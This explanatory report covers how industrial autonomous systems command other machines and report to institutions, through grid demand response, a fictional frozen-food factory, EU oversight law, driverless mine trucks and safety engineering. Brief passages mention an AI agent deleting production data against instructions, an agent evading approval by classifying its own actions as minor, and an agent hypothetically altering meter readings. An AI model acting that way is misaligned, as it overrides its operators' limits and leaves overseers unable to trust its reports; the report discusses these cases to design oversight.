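# Governing Industrial Machines That Command Other Machines and Report to Institutions

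## How industrial machines command other machines and report to institutions

An industrial autonomous system selects and carries out actions on physical equipment without a person choosing each one. Examples include driverless haul trucks in mines and software that shifts a factory's electricity use from one hour to another. Such systems rarely work alone. The output of one becomes a command, request or input for the next, and a series of automated decisions linked in this way is called a decision chain. Decision chains cross company boundaries, and most include an institution (a company, grid operator, regulator or court) that receives a machine's reports or sends it orders. Governing a chain means settling who may make which decisions and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

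*Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains* (Casanovas and Noriega, 2026) starts from the US Defense Science Board's 2016 definition, on which autonomy comes from delegating a decision to an authorised entity that then acts within set boundaries. An automated system, such as a thermostat, follows fixed rules with no room for deviation, whereas an autonomous one has to put together possible courses of action and choose among them, as software does when it weighs tomorrow's power prices against tomorrow's orders and picks a machine to slow down. Decision chains usually mix the two, so an autonomous system may well be sending instructions to an automated one that carries out anything within its settings.

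### The layers of industrial control

Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers and networks that sense and control physical equipment. The Purdue model, the usual map of OT, arranges the parts of a plant in numbered levels, from the equipment itself up to the company's offices. The table takes its levels and AI uses from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. The factory is a fictional example.

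| Level | What it contains | In the invented factory | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Pump motor, tank level sensor | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Pump controller | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control systems, operators' screens | Pump-house screen and alarms | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to operators |
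| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, stores of past readings | Energy management software | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Purchasing, billing, contracts | AI agents and language models for workflow; analysis of plant and office data |

Measurements travel up these levels and instructions travel down. A programmable logic controller, the standard device at level 1, is a small, rugged computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a short program and sets its outputs. The supervisory system above it gathers readings from several controllers, shows them to operators and sends down new targets.

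CISA's examples mix established and potential uses, without figures on how many plants have adopted each. Most of the examples at levels 0 to 3 use predictive models, while large language models appear mainly in the business layers, where they may work on data exported from the plant. In nearly every use in the last column, a model flags, forecasts or recommends, and then a person or an older program acts. Level 1 is the main exception, since a model inside a controller can help balance loads or hold equipment in a safe state. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment where no person is in the loop, but they also expect vendors to sell more devices whose built-in AI can modify control.

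In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, Bucci and Lu hold that a system exercises authority when it commits resources or changes the state of its surroundings, but not when it only analyses or recommends. A system can start to exercise authority without any change to its model. Suppose a program forecasts that a bearing will fail within a week, and a technician reads the forecast and decides what to do. If the plant later connects the program to a scheduler that stops the motor automatically, the same forecast works as a command.

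### How one machine acts on another

A machine-to-machine link is a point in the chain where one machine affects what another does, and it can take four forms. A command sets what the receiving machine will do. A request or bargain lets the receiving machine refuse or name a price. A veto blocks an action that another machine has proposed or begun. A shared signal reaches many machines at once, and each responds by its own rules.

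Electricity grids offer working examples. For decades, utilities have been getting customers' equipment to use less power at times when it is harder to supply, a practice called demand response. *Transforming Demand Response using OpenADR 3.0* (Nordman, Parker and colleagues, 2024) traces its history. Utilities began with plain commands, sent by radio or power line, that switched water heaters and air conditioners off and on. Around the turn of the century they moved towards "events", in which customers agree in advance to cut their use for a set period when the utility calls on them, perhaps a dozen times a year. Some newer designs are closer to bargaining. If a customer wants to charge an electric car faster, an automated system can send the utility a request for extra capacity, which the utility grants, grants for a fee or refuses. In "transactive" schemes, which nobody has yet used at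 significant scale, customers submit bids and must then run their equipment according to which bids succeed.

A changing electricity price is a signal shared by many devices, not an instruction to any particular freezer or charger, and its effect depends on how they all respond together. Nordman and colleagues point out that low prices may worsen some local overloads, since many devices will switch on at once. Their paper covers homes and commercial buildings, not industrial customers, but machines in heavy industry communicate in the same ways. Cooper, in *Autonomous mining’s next challenge*, describes mines in China where a central dispatch system coordinates a fleet of driverless trucks, while the trucks and remotely operated excavators exchange signals in real time about where to stop and when a load is complete.

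Vetoes are routine in factories. A controller exercises one when it blocks a pump from starting against a closed valve. A safety system does the same when equipment exceeds its limits. It is a separate, simpler control system that brings the equipment to a safe state (a condition, often a stop, that causes no harm). In practice the four forms overlap. A request with a heavy penalty for refusal works much like a command, and so can a very high price.

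Machines send reports to institutions and receive orders from them. OpenADR, the message standard that Nordman and colleagues write about, provides for both. Events go towards the customer's equipment and reports come back, and each consists of a set of time intervals. Its designers assumed automation from the beginning, and the "A" in the name stands for "automated". The IEC (2018), which sets international standards for electrical technology, covers the same kind of communication between grid operators, their customers and the firms in between. Orders can also be stricter than a request to save power. In parts of Australia, network companies send customers a changing limit on how much solar power they may export, and the communication is one-way.

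### One chain, from the grid to a pump

Once a chain has several owners, different parties can hold capability, authority, accountability and liability, four terms that people often use interchangeably. Capability is what a system can technically do. Authority is what a system or person is permitted to decide or do. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or repair it. Delegation, which means handing over a task with limited authority to carry it out, can divide the four among different parties.

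The invented factory makes frozen food. Its pump fills a tank that supplies cooling water to the factory's freezers and, under a contract, to a neighbour's cold store. The factory takes part in demand response through an aggregator, a company that controls equipment at many sites and earns money from the grid by changing how that equipment runs.

At three o'clock on a hot afternoon, the grid operator's software forecasts a shortage between five and six and sends the aggregator an event requesting a 20-megawatt cut. Their contract permits twelve such events a year, so the operator has the authority to ask, but it has no technical means of reaching any pump. The operator must explain to its regulator any event that proves unnecessary, and the aggregator pays a contractual penalty if it doesn't deliver the cut.

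The aggregator's software divides the cut among its sites and asks the factory to reduce its load by 300 kilowatts. When the aggregator's technicians installed the connection, they gave themselves remote access to the pump controller for testing, and nobody ever removed it. The aggregator can therefore stop the pump, but it lacks the authority to do so, because its contract allows it only to request a reduction and leaves the choice of equipment to the factory. A human employee with an old key to the pump house would probably know not to use it. Bucci and Lu argue that software has no such norms, so without explicit controls a system acts up to the limit of what it can do. If the aggregator's software did stop the pump, the aggregator would owe the factory an explanation and probably damages.

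Next, the factory's energy agent, at level 3, reads the production schedule and compares the machines that could slow down. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools or other systems. This agent chooses the pump, because a full tank holds several hours of water, and commands the pump controller to run at 40 per cent speed from five to six. The plant manager has set the agent's operating limits, the range of states and actions within which a machine may act by itself. The agent may not run the pump below 40 per cent speed or slow it when the tank is less than a third full. The agent is technically able to send any speed, but the controller enforces the second limit by vetoing a slowdown whenever the level sensor reads below a third.

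The message changes form along the way. In the factory, the operator's event specified an amount of power and an hour, but the command that reaches the pump specifies a speed. That command doesn't include who wanted the reduction or why, unless somebody designed the system to attach this information. *DER & Grid Code Management with OpenADR 3*, a guide from the OpenADR Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, describes a similar translation for small generators and batteries, where a grid signal becomes a set of device controls in a different protocol.

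Suppose the level sensor stuck at half full that morning and the tank is nearly empty. The controller issues no veto because the sensor still reads half full. At twenty to six the tank runs dry and the neighbour's refrigeration shuts down. By the time anyone notices the next day, the stock has thawed.

Every machine in the chain stayed within its authority. The agent's log will help people reconstruct what happened that evening, but a program cannot face consequences, so accountability falls on the plant manager who set the limits, and perhaps on the contractor who should have tested the sensor. Liability can fall on different parties. The neighbour has a contract with the factory and so claims against it, and the factory may then try to recover the money from the sensor's maker or the agent's supplier. The plant manager may therefore have to explain what happened while the factory's insurer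 pays for it.

A compliance report still goes back up the chain. The agent sends the factory's meter readings to the aggregator, whose software adds up the sites and files a total with the grid operator. The reduction is an estimate, since schemes of this kind usually compare demand on the day of an event with demand on normal days. Here the estimate is good and the report is correct, because the factory did cut its demand by 300 kilowatts for an hour. The report contains nothing about the tank, because the scheme measures electricity. The agent could have altered the readings before sending them, although it had authority only to pass them on. The aggregator is accountable to the operator for the total and would have to return any payment for reductions that never took place.

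### How common such systems are

Mining has the clearest figures because driverless trucks are easier to count than links between pieces of software. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) reports 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines worldwide in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. The total includes trucks that are ready to run autonomously but may still have drivers, so fewer are actually driving themselves. China's count is up from 562 in 2024 and 2,090 in July 2025, according to earlier GlobalData figures published by the trade outlet Mining Technology.

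Roughly one in ten of China's mining trucks now runs without a driver, and as many as 500 operate at once at large coal mines, according to Reuters' *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026). CiDi, a Chinese company that sells these systems, says one person can monitor about 100 trucks remotely. This person is a supervisor, meaning someone who watches a machine working by itself and can stop or redirect it. A supervisor who can monitor 100 trucks may be able to deal with far fewer if several go wrong at once.

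These systems are already in commercial use. Komatsu (2026), the Japanese manufacturer that brought the first commercial system to market in 2008, commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck of the largest class in April, and its customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material with the system. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* that about 90 per cent of haul trucks at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia are autonomous, and that staff monitor them from Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away. Mines suit the technology because one company controls the roads, the traffic rules and who comes in. Even there, driverless trucks sometimes share the site with human drivers. Cooper describes a coal mine in north-west China that, by CiDi's account, had 56 driverless trucks and about 500 vehicles with drivers.

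Factories have far more machines, but the totals are a poorer measure of autonomy. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record stock of 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the stock seven years earlier, and over 600,000 new installations that year. The count includes robots that are automated but not autonomous, such as a welding arm that repeats one path all day. On the grid, Nordman and colleagues describe the previous version of OpenADR as the most widely used demand response protocol in the world, mostly for messages such as those between a utility and an aggregator. The upper part of the pump's chain is therefore ordinary practice. An AI agent that chooses which machine to slow and then commands it goes further than most of the plant-level uses on CISA's list.

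### A subject without a single home

No single body of law or research covers these chains. Safety engineering deals with limits and stops, grid rules with who may call on whose equipment, product law with defective goods, and research on AI agents with permissions and oversight. These fields also use terms that do not match. Casanovas and Noriega draw on common law, civil law and ethics to clarify autonomy, delegated agency, harm and liability, and they conclude that the legal sense of "autonomy" comes from a network of related concepts rather than a single definition. Technical standards have a similar gap. CISA and its partners find that international AI standards broadly fit office computing but include little specific to industrial plants.

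Proposals for governing these chains fall into five groups, and most real arrangements combine elements of more than one. The most familiar approach is to have a person approve important commands, or supervise and step in. Engineers often prefer to let the complex machine act freely within limits that a simpler, independent machine enforces. A third approach, with roots in computer security, is to attach an explicit, limited permission to every task and pass it down the chain with the work. A fourth is to leave the internal arrangements to the company and hold it liable for whatever its machines do. The fifth is to connect public bodies directly to the machines, so that a regulator or grid operator can monitor them itself and command them when necessary.

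## The view that a person must approve or supervise important commands

Supporters of this view argue first that a person in the plant may know things an agent does not. In the frozen-food factory, the energy agent slowed the pump while a stuck sensor showed the tank half full. An operator who had looked into the tank that morning, or who remembered the same sensor sticking last winter, might have refused the command. Nobody had given the agent that information, and nobody could write down beforehand everything an experienced operator might notice. CISA and its partner agencies say more generally that operators supply context and that their oversight helps catch errors in an AI system's performance.

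A person can also answer for a decision. After the tank ran dry, an investigator could ask an operator why she approved the slowdown and compare her account with her colleagues'. Her employer could discipline her, and in a serious case a court could punish her. An AI agent can also generate an explanation, but it may not match the process that produced the command. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents' decisions are hard to audit and that seemingly identical prompts can lead to different actions. Supporters also expect an operator who will have to explain her decision to be more likely to check the tank before approving a command.

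CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need to run a plant when the automation fails, and they count maintaining those skills among the benefits of human oversight. This argument for approval is weaker than it looks, because approving a pump's speed on a screen is poor practice for controlling the pump by hand. To keep those skills, staff also need regular periods of manual operation.

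### Approval, supervision and review

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several jobs. One is approval, in which a command waits until a person accepts it. The main advantage is that nothing happens if nobody responds. The grid operator sent its event at three o'clock for a cut at five, so a shift manager at the factory had enough time to approve or refuse the pump's new speed. A system that corrects the grid's frequency within seconds could not wait for approval.

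Under supervision, the machine acts without waiting for approval and continues unless the supervisor intervenes. The protection therefore depends on the supervisor noticing a problem in time, which research on reaction time and attention gives reason to doubt. It also depends on whether stopping the machine is safe. Stopping the factory's pump would have emptied the tank sooner. The supervisor would have needed the ability to speed up the pump and a reason to suspect the sensor.

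Review comes after the action, so it works best for actions that somebody can undo. A manager who reads the logs every Monday may notice that the tank level never changes and send someone to fix the sensor, but by then the neighbour's stock has thawed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all of these controls at different points in an agent's work, and they pair later audits with the ability to reverse its actions.

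Where the person sits in the chain matters just as much. An approver at the grid operator would see a request for 20 megawatts and not know that the tank existed. An approver at the aggregator would see 300 kilowatts at one site among many. If every site contributed as much as the factory, each event would involve about 67 sites, and twelve events a year would require about 800 approvals. Only an approver at the factory could weigh the consequences for the freezers. Even her screen would show a half-full tank, though, and approval adds little if the approver sees only the misleading readings that the machine used.

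### What the security agencies recommend

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners cite safety and latency, the delay before a system responds, as reasons to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. The concern about latency seems to be that an AI system may miss the strict timing that some control tasks require. People are slower still, so for the fastest tasks the recommendation in practice favours conventional automation, with AI limited to giving advice.

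When an AI system only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. When it influences control directly, they urge caution, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If the AI is rewriting control logic, they want points at which a person must intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a change of state or the reading of an alternative sensor. They also recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and what they can see and hear. This advice might well have saved the factory's stock, because a second level sensor that disagreed with the first could have delayed the slowdown until someone went to look.

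The other main demand is that every process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that owners decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens. The agencies also want contracts to let the plant's operator, not the vendor, switch AI features on and off. How well a manual fallback works depends on the people available to run it, so the worry about lost skills is a practical one. Before a process reverts, poor AI can make their job harder, because false alarms distract them and can lead them to make errors.

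The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," which here means protection against physical harm from the equipment under control. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. The principle leaves open which humans are responsible, and the agencies tell owners to agree on roles with the AI developer, the equipment supplier and any contractor that integrates or manages the system.

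The May 2026 guidance on AI agents is mainly about office and corporate computing, and refers readers to the December document for industrial plants. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as the first guidance from the "Five Eyes" allies specifically on AI agents. It is more exact than the December document about how approval should work. Its most important addition is that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, since an agent that could classify its own actions as minor could avoid the check altogether.

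The agencies recommend sorting actions by likely impact, probability of harm and reversibility. An agent should get a person's approval before taking any high-impact action or any step where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The agencies accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but also want a person's approval when they are high. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, and operators should regularly test whether an agent can bypass its human checks.

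Instructing an agent to avoid dangerous commands is a poor substitute for requiring human approval. Crowell & Moring describe an AI agent at a technology company that deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, although it had been instructed not to guess and not to run destructive or irreversible commands. If the agent had needed an approval that it had no technical means of bypassing, someone would have had the chance to refuse. The firm also quotes a forecast by Gartner, a research company, that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. If each agent needed one two-minute approval a day, the company would spend 5,000 hours of staff time on approvals every day. Deciding which commands need approval therefore matters a great deal, because people can give proper attention to only a small share of what agents do.

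In the May guidance, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they also describe in detail how a person should approve high-stakes actions. They probably intend approval as a backstop to prevent an agent with a modest task from drifting into a dangerous one, since they also ask for controls against that drift. If so, they probably would not recommend an energy agent that can empty a neighbour's cooling tank, even with human approval. After a later incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the agencies, again advised keeping a person in place to review, approve and monitor what agents do.

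### The duty of human oversight in EU law

All of that guidance is voluntary. The EU is turning part of the same view into law, for fewer systems and on a slower timetable than legislators first planned.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. It can also qualify as a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or as a safety component of such a product, if an outside body must assess the product.

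Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry doesn't include ordinary factories and mines. Coverage therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, changed that definition. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

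Software that monitors the pressure in a water main to prevent a burst fairly clearly fits the definition. A program that reschedules a water company's pumps to save electricity does not, unless a fault in it could hurt someone. Demand response is harder to classify. A mistaken command is harmless if it goes to one freezer, but it might destabilise the local electricity supply if it goes to thousands of sites at once. The definition does not make clear which of these counts as the system's failure.

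Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 applies. In the current text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system's provider (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it), or do both. The measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

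- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article, Article 26, requires the deployer to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

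Nothing in this list requires anyone to approve commands one by one. The Act requires human confirmation in one area, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify a match before the deployer acts on it. For water and power systems, legislators chose supervision with the power to intervene. Article 14 also covers each AI system separately. If the software of the grid operator, the aggregator and the factory all counted as high-risk, each system would need its own overseers, but the article assigns nobody to watch the commands that pass between the systems.

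These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), less than a week before the original date. The Machinery Regulation, a separate law on machine safety, has its own timetable.

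| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules for supervising autonomous mobile machinery |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I; latest date for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |
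| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk AI intended for use by public authorities, including older systems |

A company that lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, so plants could still be running AI well into the 2040s that never had to satisfy Article 14.

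Until the Omnibus, an AI safety component in a machine could fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Legislators have now moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so most of the Act, including Article 14, no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the change as a way to remove the overlap while keeping an equivalent level of protection. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including requirements on human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It remains open how the Commission will translate "override or reverse" into rules for a robot arm or a driverless loader.

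### A supervisor for every autonomous vehicle

The Machinery Regulation already requires one form of human oversight, and this requirement starts earlier. Section 3.2.4 of the Regulation's own Annex III covers autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without an operator in constant control. Typical examples are warehouse vehicles, driverless tractors and mine trucks. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function and must be unable to operate when that function is inactive.

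HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, explains in a paper for manufacturers that the function must let a supervisor receive information from the machine remotely. Under the Regulation, that information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert her to any present or approaching situation that is dangerous or unforeseen and needs her intervention.

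By design, she can then only stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must permit these orders only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when its protective devices are working. The supervisory function does not include steering the machine by remote control or choosing its next task. The Regulation also defines supervision as non-permanent monitoring, so the supervisor need not watch all the time. The design relies on the machine to detect a problem and alert her. A truck with a failed sensor may not detect the problem, much as the factory's pump controller did not.

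Other provisions reduce the need for the supervisor to step in. According to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the instructions for an autonomous mobile machine must specify its intended travel, working areas and danger zones, which helps the buyer keep people out of its way. Buyers may also take on more duties than they expect. HMS Networks points out that adding a new type of machine to a plant requires at least a new risk analysis. If the analysis reveals new or greater hazards for the whole system, the plant's owner becomes the system's legal manufacturer and must meet the Regulation's requirements. This may be as important as the supervisor when a chain includes machines from several suppliers, because it gives one company a duty to examine how they work together.

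### Driverless trucks, the longest trial

Driverless haulage in mines has tested human supervision longer than any other arrangement of this kind. Details vary by manufacturer, but central software generally holds a digital map of the mine's roads, loading points and dumps. When a truck has emptied its load, the software assigns it to an excavator and gives it a route. It then reserves the stretch of road ahead for that truck, and another truck whose route crosses that stretch waits until the first has cleared it. One machine thus grants right of way to others all day long. The trucks locate themselves by satellite, scan for obstacles with their own sensors, and stop if they lose contact with the central system.

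Control-room staff do not approve these decisions. They set production priorities, update the map when a road or dump moves, close areas for maintenance and deal with trucks that have stopped. A truck may stop because it cannot classify an object it has detected, and someone then has to find out whether the object is a rock or a shadow before the truck moves again. CiDi says one person can monitor 100 trucks, but that person could not realistically approve every assignment. If each truck received a new assignment every 20 minutes, they would have to approve one every 12 seconds.

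Western Australia has some of the largest autonomous mining fleets. In *Autonomous safety code a world first* (2015), the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum called its code of practice the first in the world for safe autonomous mining. The working group that wrote the code included mine operators and equipment manufacturers. Parliament has since replaced the mining safety law under which the minister approved it, but WorkSafe Western Australia, the current regulator, still publishes the code.

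Mines could depart from the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), if they used another method that was at least as safe. Courts could still treat the code as evidence of what people in the industry knew about a hazard and of what precautions were reasonably practicable, and inspectors could refer to it when ordering improvements or prohibiting work.

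It divides responsibility between the system's builder and the mine that runs it. The builder should tell the mine which risks remain after design, supply the performance figures the mine needs for its safety plans, such as how the system responds, and make recommendations on cyber security. The mine should assess the risks at its own site, train its workers, set up a process for managing changes, and check that any radios, servers or positioning equipment it supplies meet the builder's requirements. It should also record incidents and investigate them in consultation with the builder and the regulator. Before doing any of this, the mine must submit a project management plan, so public officials examine the arrangement as a whole and leave individual commands to the software.

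Supervision has a modest place among the code's controls. The department puts the most weight on measures that remove a danger or make it less likely: stopping work in bad weather, giving people another route, restricting certain functions to authorised staff, and separating driverless trucks from vehicles with drivers where possible. If those measures fail, the system should fail to a safe state. Supervision and management oversight come at the end of a list that also includes safe design, control of changes and training. The code does not apply to remote operations centres, where supervisors of the biggest fleets work. Mining companies can cite years of driverless operation under human supervision, but that record probably owes much to empty roads and automatic stops.

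Known collisions fit that interpretation. In August 2014 a driverless truck at an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region turned across the path of a water cart, and the two collided. The cart's driver did not know where the truck was about to go. In its incident report, the state regulator pointed to weaknesses in how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system when the roads changed. The most important human decisions came before the shift, when people drew the map. A supervisor watching the truck would have seen it following an authorised route until moments before the impact.

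Driverless trucks have also hit each other. In February 2019, one ran into another at low speed at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, and the company said that its autonomous system had not failed. The following month, two trucks came into contact at BHP's Jimblebar mine, reportedly after heavy rain. No driver was at risk in either collision. The brief public accounts omit the distances driven and the number of near misses, so they cannot show whether driverless trucks collide more or less often than trucks with drivers. People in a mine can anticipate wet ground, and the code's first example of a primary control is to cease operations in adverse weather. A control room can stop the whole fleet before any truck starts to slide.

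## The view that a simpler, independent machine should set the limits

Driverless haul trucks have automatic stops that work whether or not anybody is watching. Safety engineers want to protect the rest of the chain in the same way. They would let a complex controller optimise freely, provided that a simple system, built and tested separately, can always overrule it.

Supporters of this view argue that a simpler machine is easier to check. An energy agent may meet millions of combinations of prices, orders and sensor readings, and no test programme could cover them all. A float switch that starts a pump when the water drops below a mark has two positions, and a technician can try both in a few minutes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that the simple system does not become harder to verify as the complex one grows, and that engineers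 need not verify it again when the complex one changes. This saves a lot of work with AI, because a supplier may update a model several times a year and few plants could afford to prove every version safe from scratch.

The frozen-food factory's pump controller already enforced a limit of this kind, but it relied on the same stuck sensor as the energy agent. A float switch near the bottom of the tank, connected directly to a relay that runs the pump at full speed, would probably have saved the neighbour's stock.

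### How a safety system works

A typical safety system has a sensor, a logic solver and a final element. The logic solver is a small computer or a set of relays that compares the sensor's reading with a fixed limit. The final element, usually a valve or a circuit breaker, carries out the response. If the pressure in a chemical reactor rises above the limit, the logic solver cuts power to the feed valve and a spring closes it. Engineers usually prefer a valve that needs power to stay open, because it also closes if the cable is cut.

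Two international standards govern most of this work. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process industries such as chemicals, oil and gas. Engineers following them list the ways the plant could seriously hurt someone and estimate how often each would begin. The ratio of that estimate to the rate of harm the company will tolerate determines how reliable the safeguards must be. If a runaway reaction would begin once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a resulting injury once in 10,000 years, the safeguards together may miss only one event in a thousand.

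A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for that reliability. These are the bands for safety systems that have to act no more than about once a year:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

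The level applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve. A logic solver certified to SIL 3 does little good if the valve it controls has rusted open.

Such a valve might wait for years without moving, so a fault can stay hidden until the valve has to work. If a device develops hidden dangerous faults at a constant rate of λ per year, and technicians test it fully every T years, its average probability of failing when needed is roughly λT/2, because a fault goes unnoticed for half a test interval on average. For a valve with a rate of 0.01 faults a year, annual tests give a probability of 0.005, within the SIL 2 band. If a busy plant lets the interval stretch to four years, the same valve's probability rises to 0.02, which is only SIL 1.

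Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and it fails in the same way every time the same conditions arise. The standards therefore also set rules for how people specify, write, review and test safety software, and these are stricter at higher levels. Machine learning fits these rules badly. An assessor can trace a requirement such as "close the valve above 12 bar" to particular lines of an ordinary program, but a trained model has no such lines. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above, and CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

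### What a shared fault does to the arithmetic

Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure starts once in ten years. The ordinary control system should vent the gas, but fails with probability 0.1. A separate safety system should then shut the feed valve, but fails with probability 0.01. If the two failures are independent, harm follows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

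Suppose instead that both safeguards measure the pressure through the same narrow pipe, and that the pipe has a 0.005 probability of being blocked, which would disable both. They then fail together with probability 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.001), or about 0.006, mostly because of the blocked pipe. Harm now occurs about once in 1,670 years, six times as often as before.

Replacing the safety system with one that is ten times as reliable hardly helps, since it lengthens the interval only to about 1,960 years. Halving the chance of a blocked pipe would lengthen it to about 2,860 years, and a second pipe could lengthen it even more.

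Shared faults often have ordinary causes. Two safeguards may depend on one power supply, or the same technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly. Engineers respond with separate cables, different makes of sensor and sometimes different maintenance staff. An attacker can also create a shared fault. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its network and tried to reprogram them. They were able to try because staff had left a physical key switch in the position that permits programming.

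The calculation also depends on how often trouble starts, and an AI controller can change that. Under IEC 61511, a company may not assume that its ordinary control system causes dangerous events less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, unless it has built that system to the standard. This rule limits what a company may claim and is not based on how learned controllers behave. If an AI controller set off the pressure rise once a year, harm in the example with the shared pipe would follow once in 167 years. Optimisation makes frequent trouble more likely, because the cheapest way to run a machine is often right at its limit. The factory's energy agent ran the pump at exactly 40 per cent, the lowest speed the plant manager allowed, where a cautious operator might have chosen 50.

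### Overruling a controller without stopping the plant

Most safety systems shut equipment down, but runtime assurance keeps it running under a different controller. In the best-known version, the Simplex design, an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine, and a switch determines when a simpler backup takes over.

The switch has to hand over control while the backup can still keep the machine safe. A truck two metres from a wall at full speed has not yet hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent a collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore separates admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint now, from recoverable ones. The recoverable states are a set of admissible states that the machine never leaves if the backup takes over in any of them. At each check, the switch may pass on the advanced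 controller's command only if the machine would remain in a recoverable state until the next check. Otherwise the backup must take over at once.

For example, a driverless truck that has a top speed of 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from top speed (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). If the brakes take a second to engage, it travels another 10 metres first, so its state is recoverable as long as any obstacle is at least 35 metres away. If the switch checks every half second, the truck may travel another 5 metres between checks, so the backup must brake at any check where the obstacle is less than 40 metres away.

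On wet ground, the same brakes might slow the truck only half as fast. It would then need 65 metres to stop, and a switch programmed with the figure for dry ground would act 25 metres too late. As Hobbs and colleagues note, a guarantee derived from a model fails when the real machine differs enough from the model. Engineers can allow for this by calculating with the worst conditions they expect, but the truck will then brake earlier than it needs to on every dry day.

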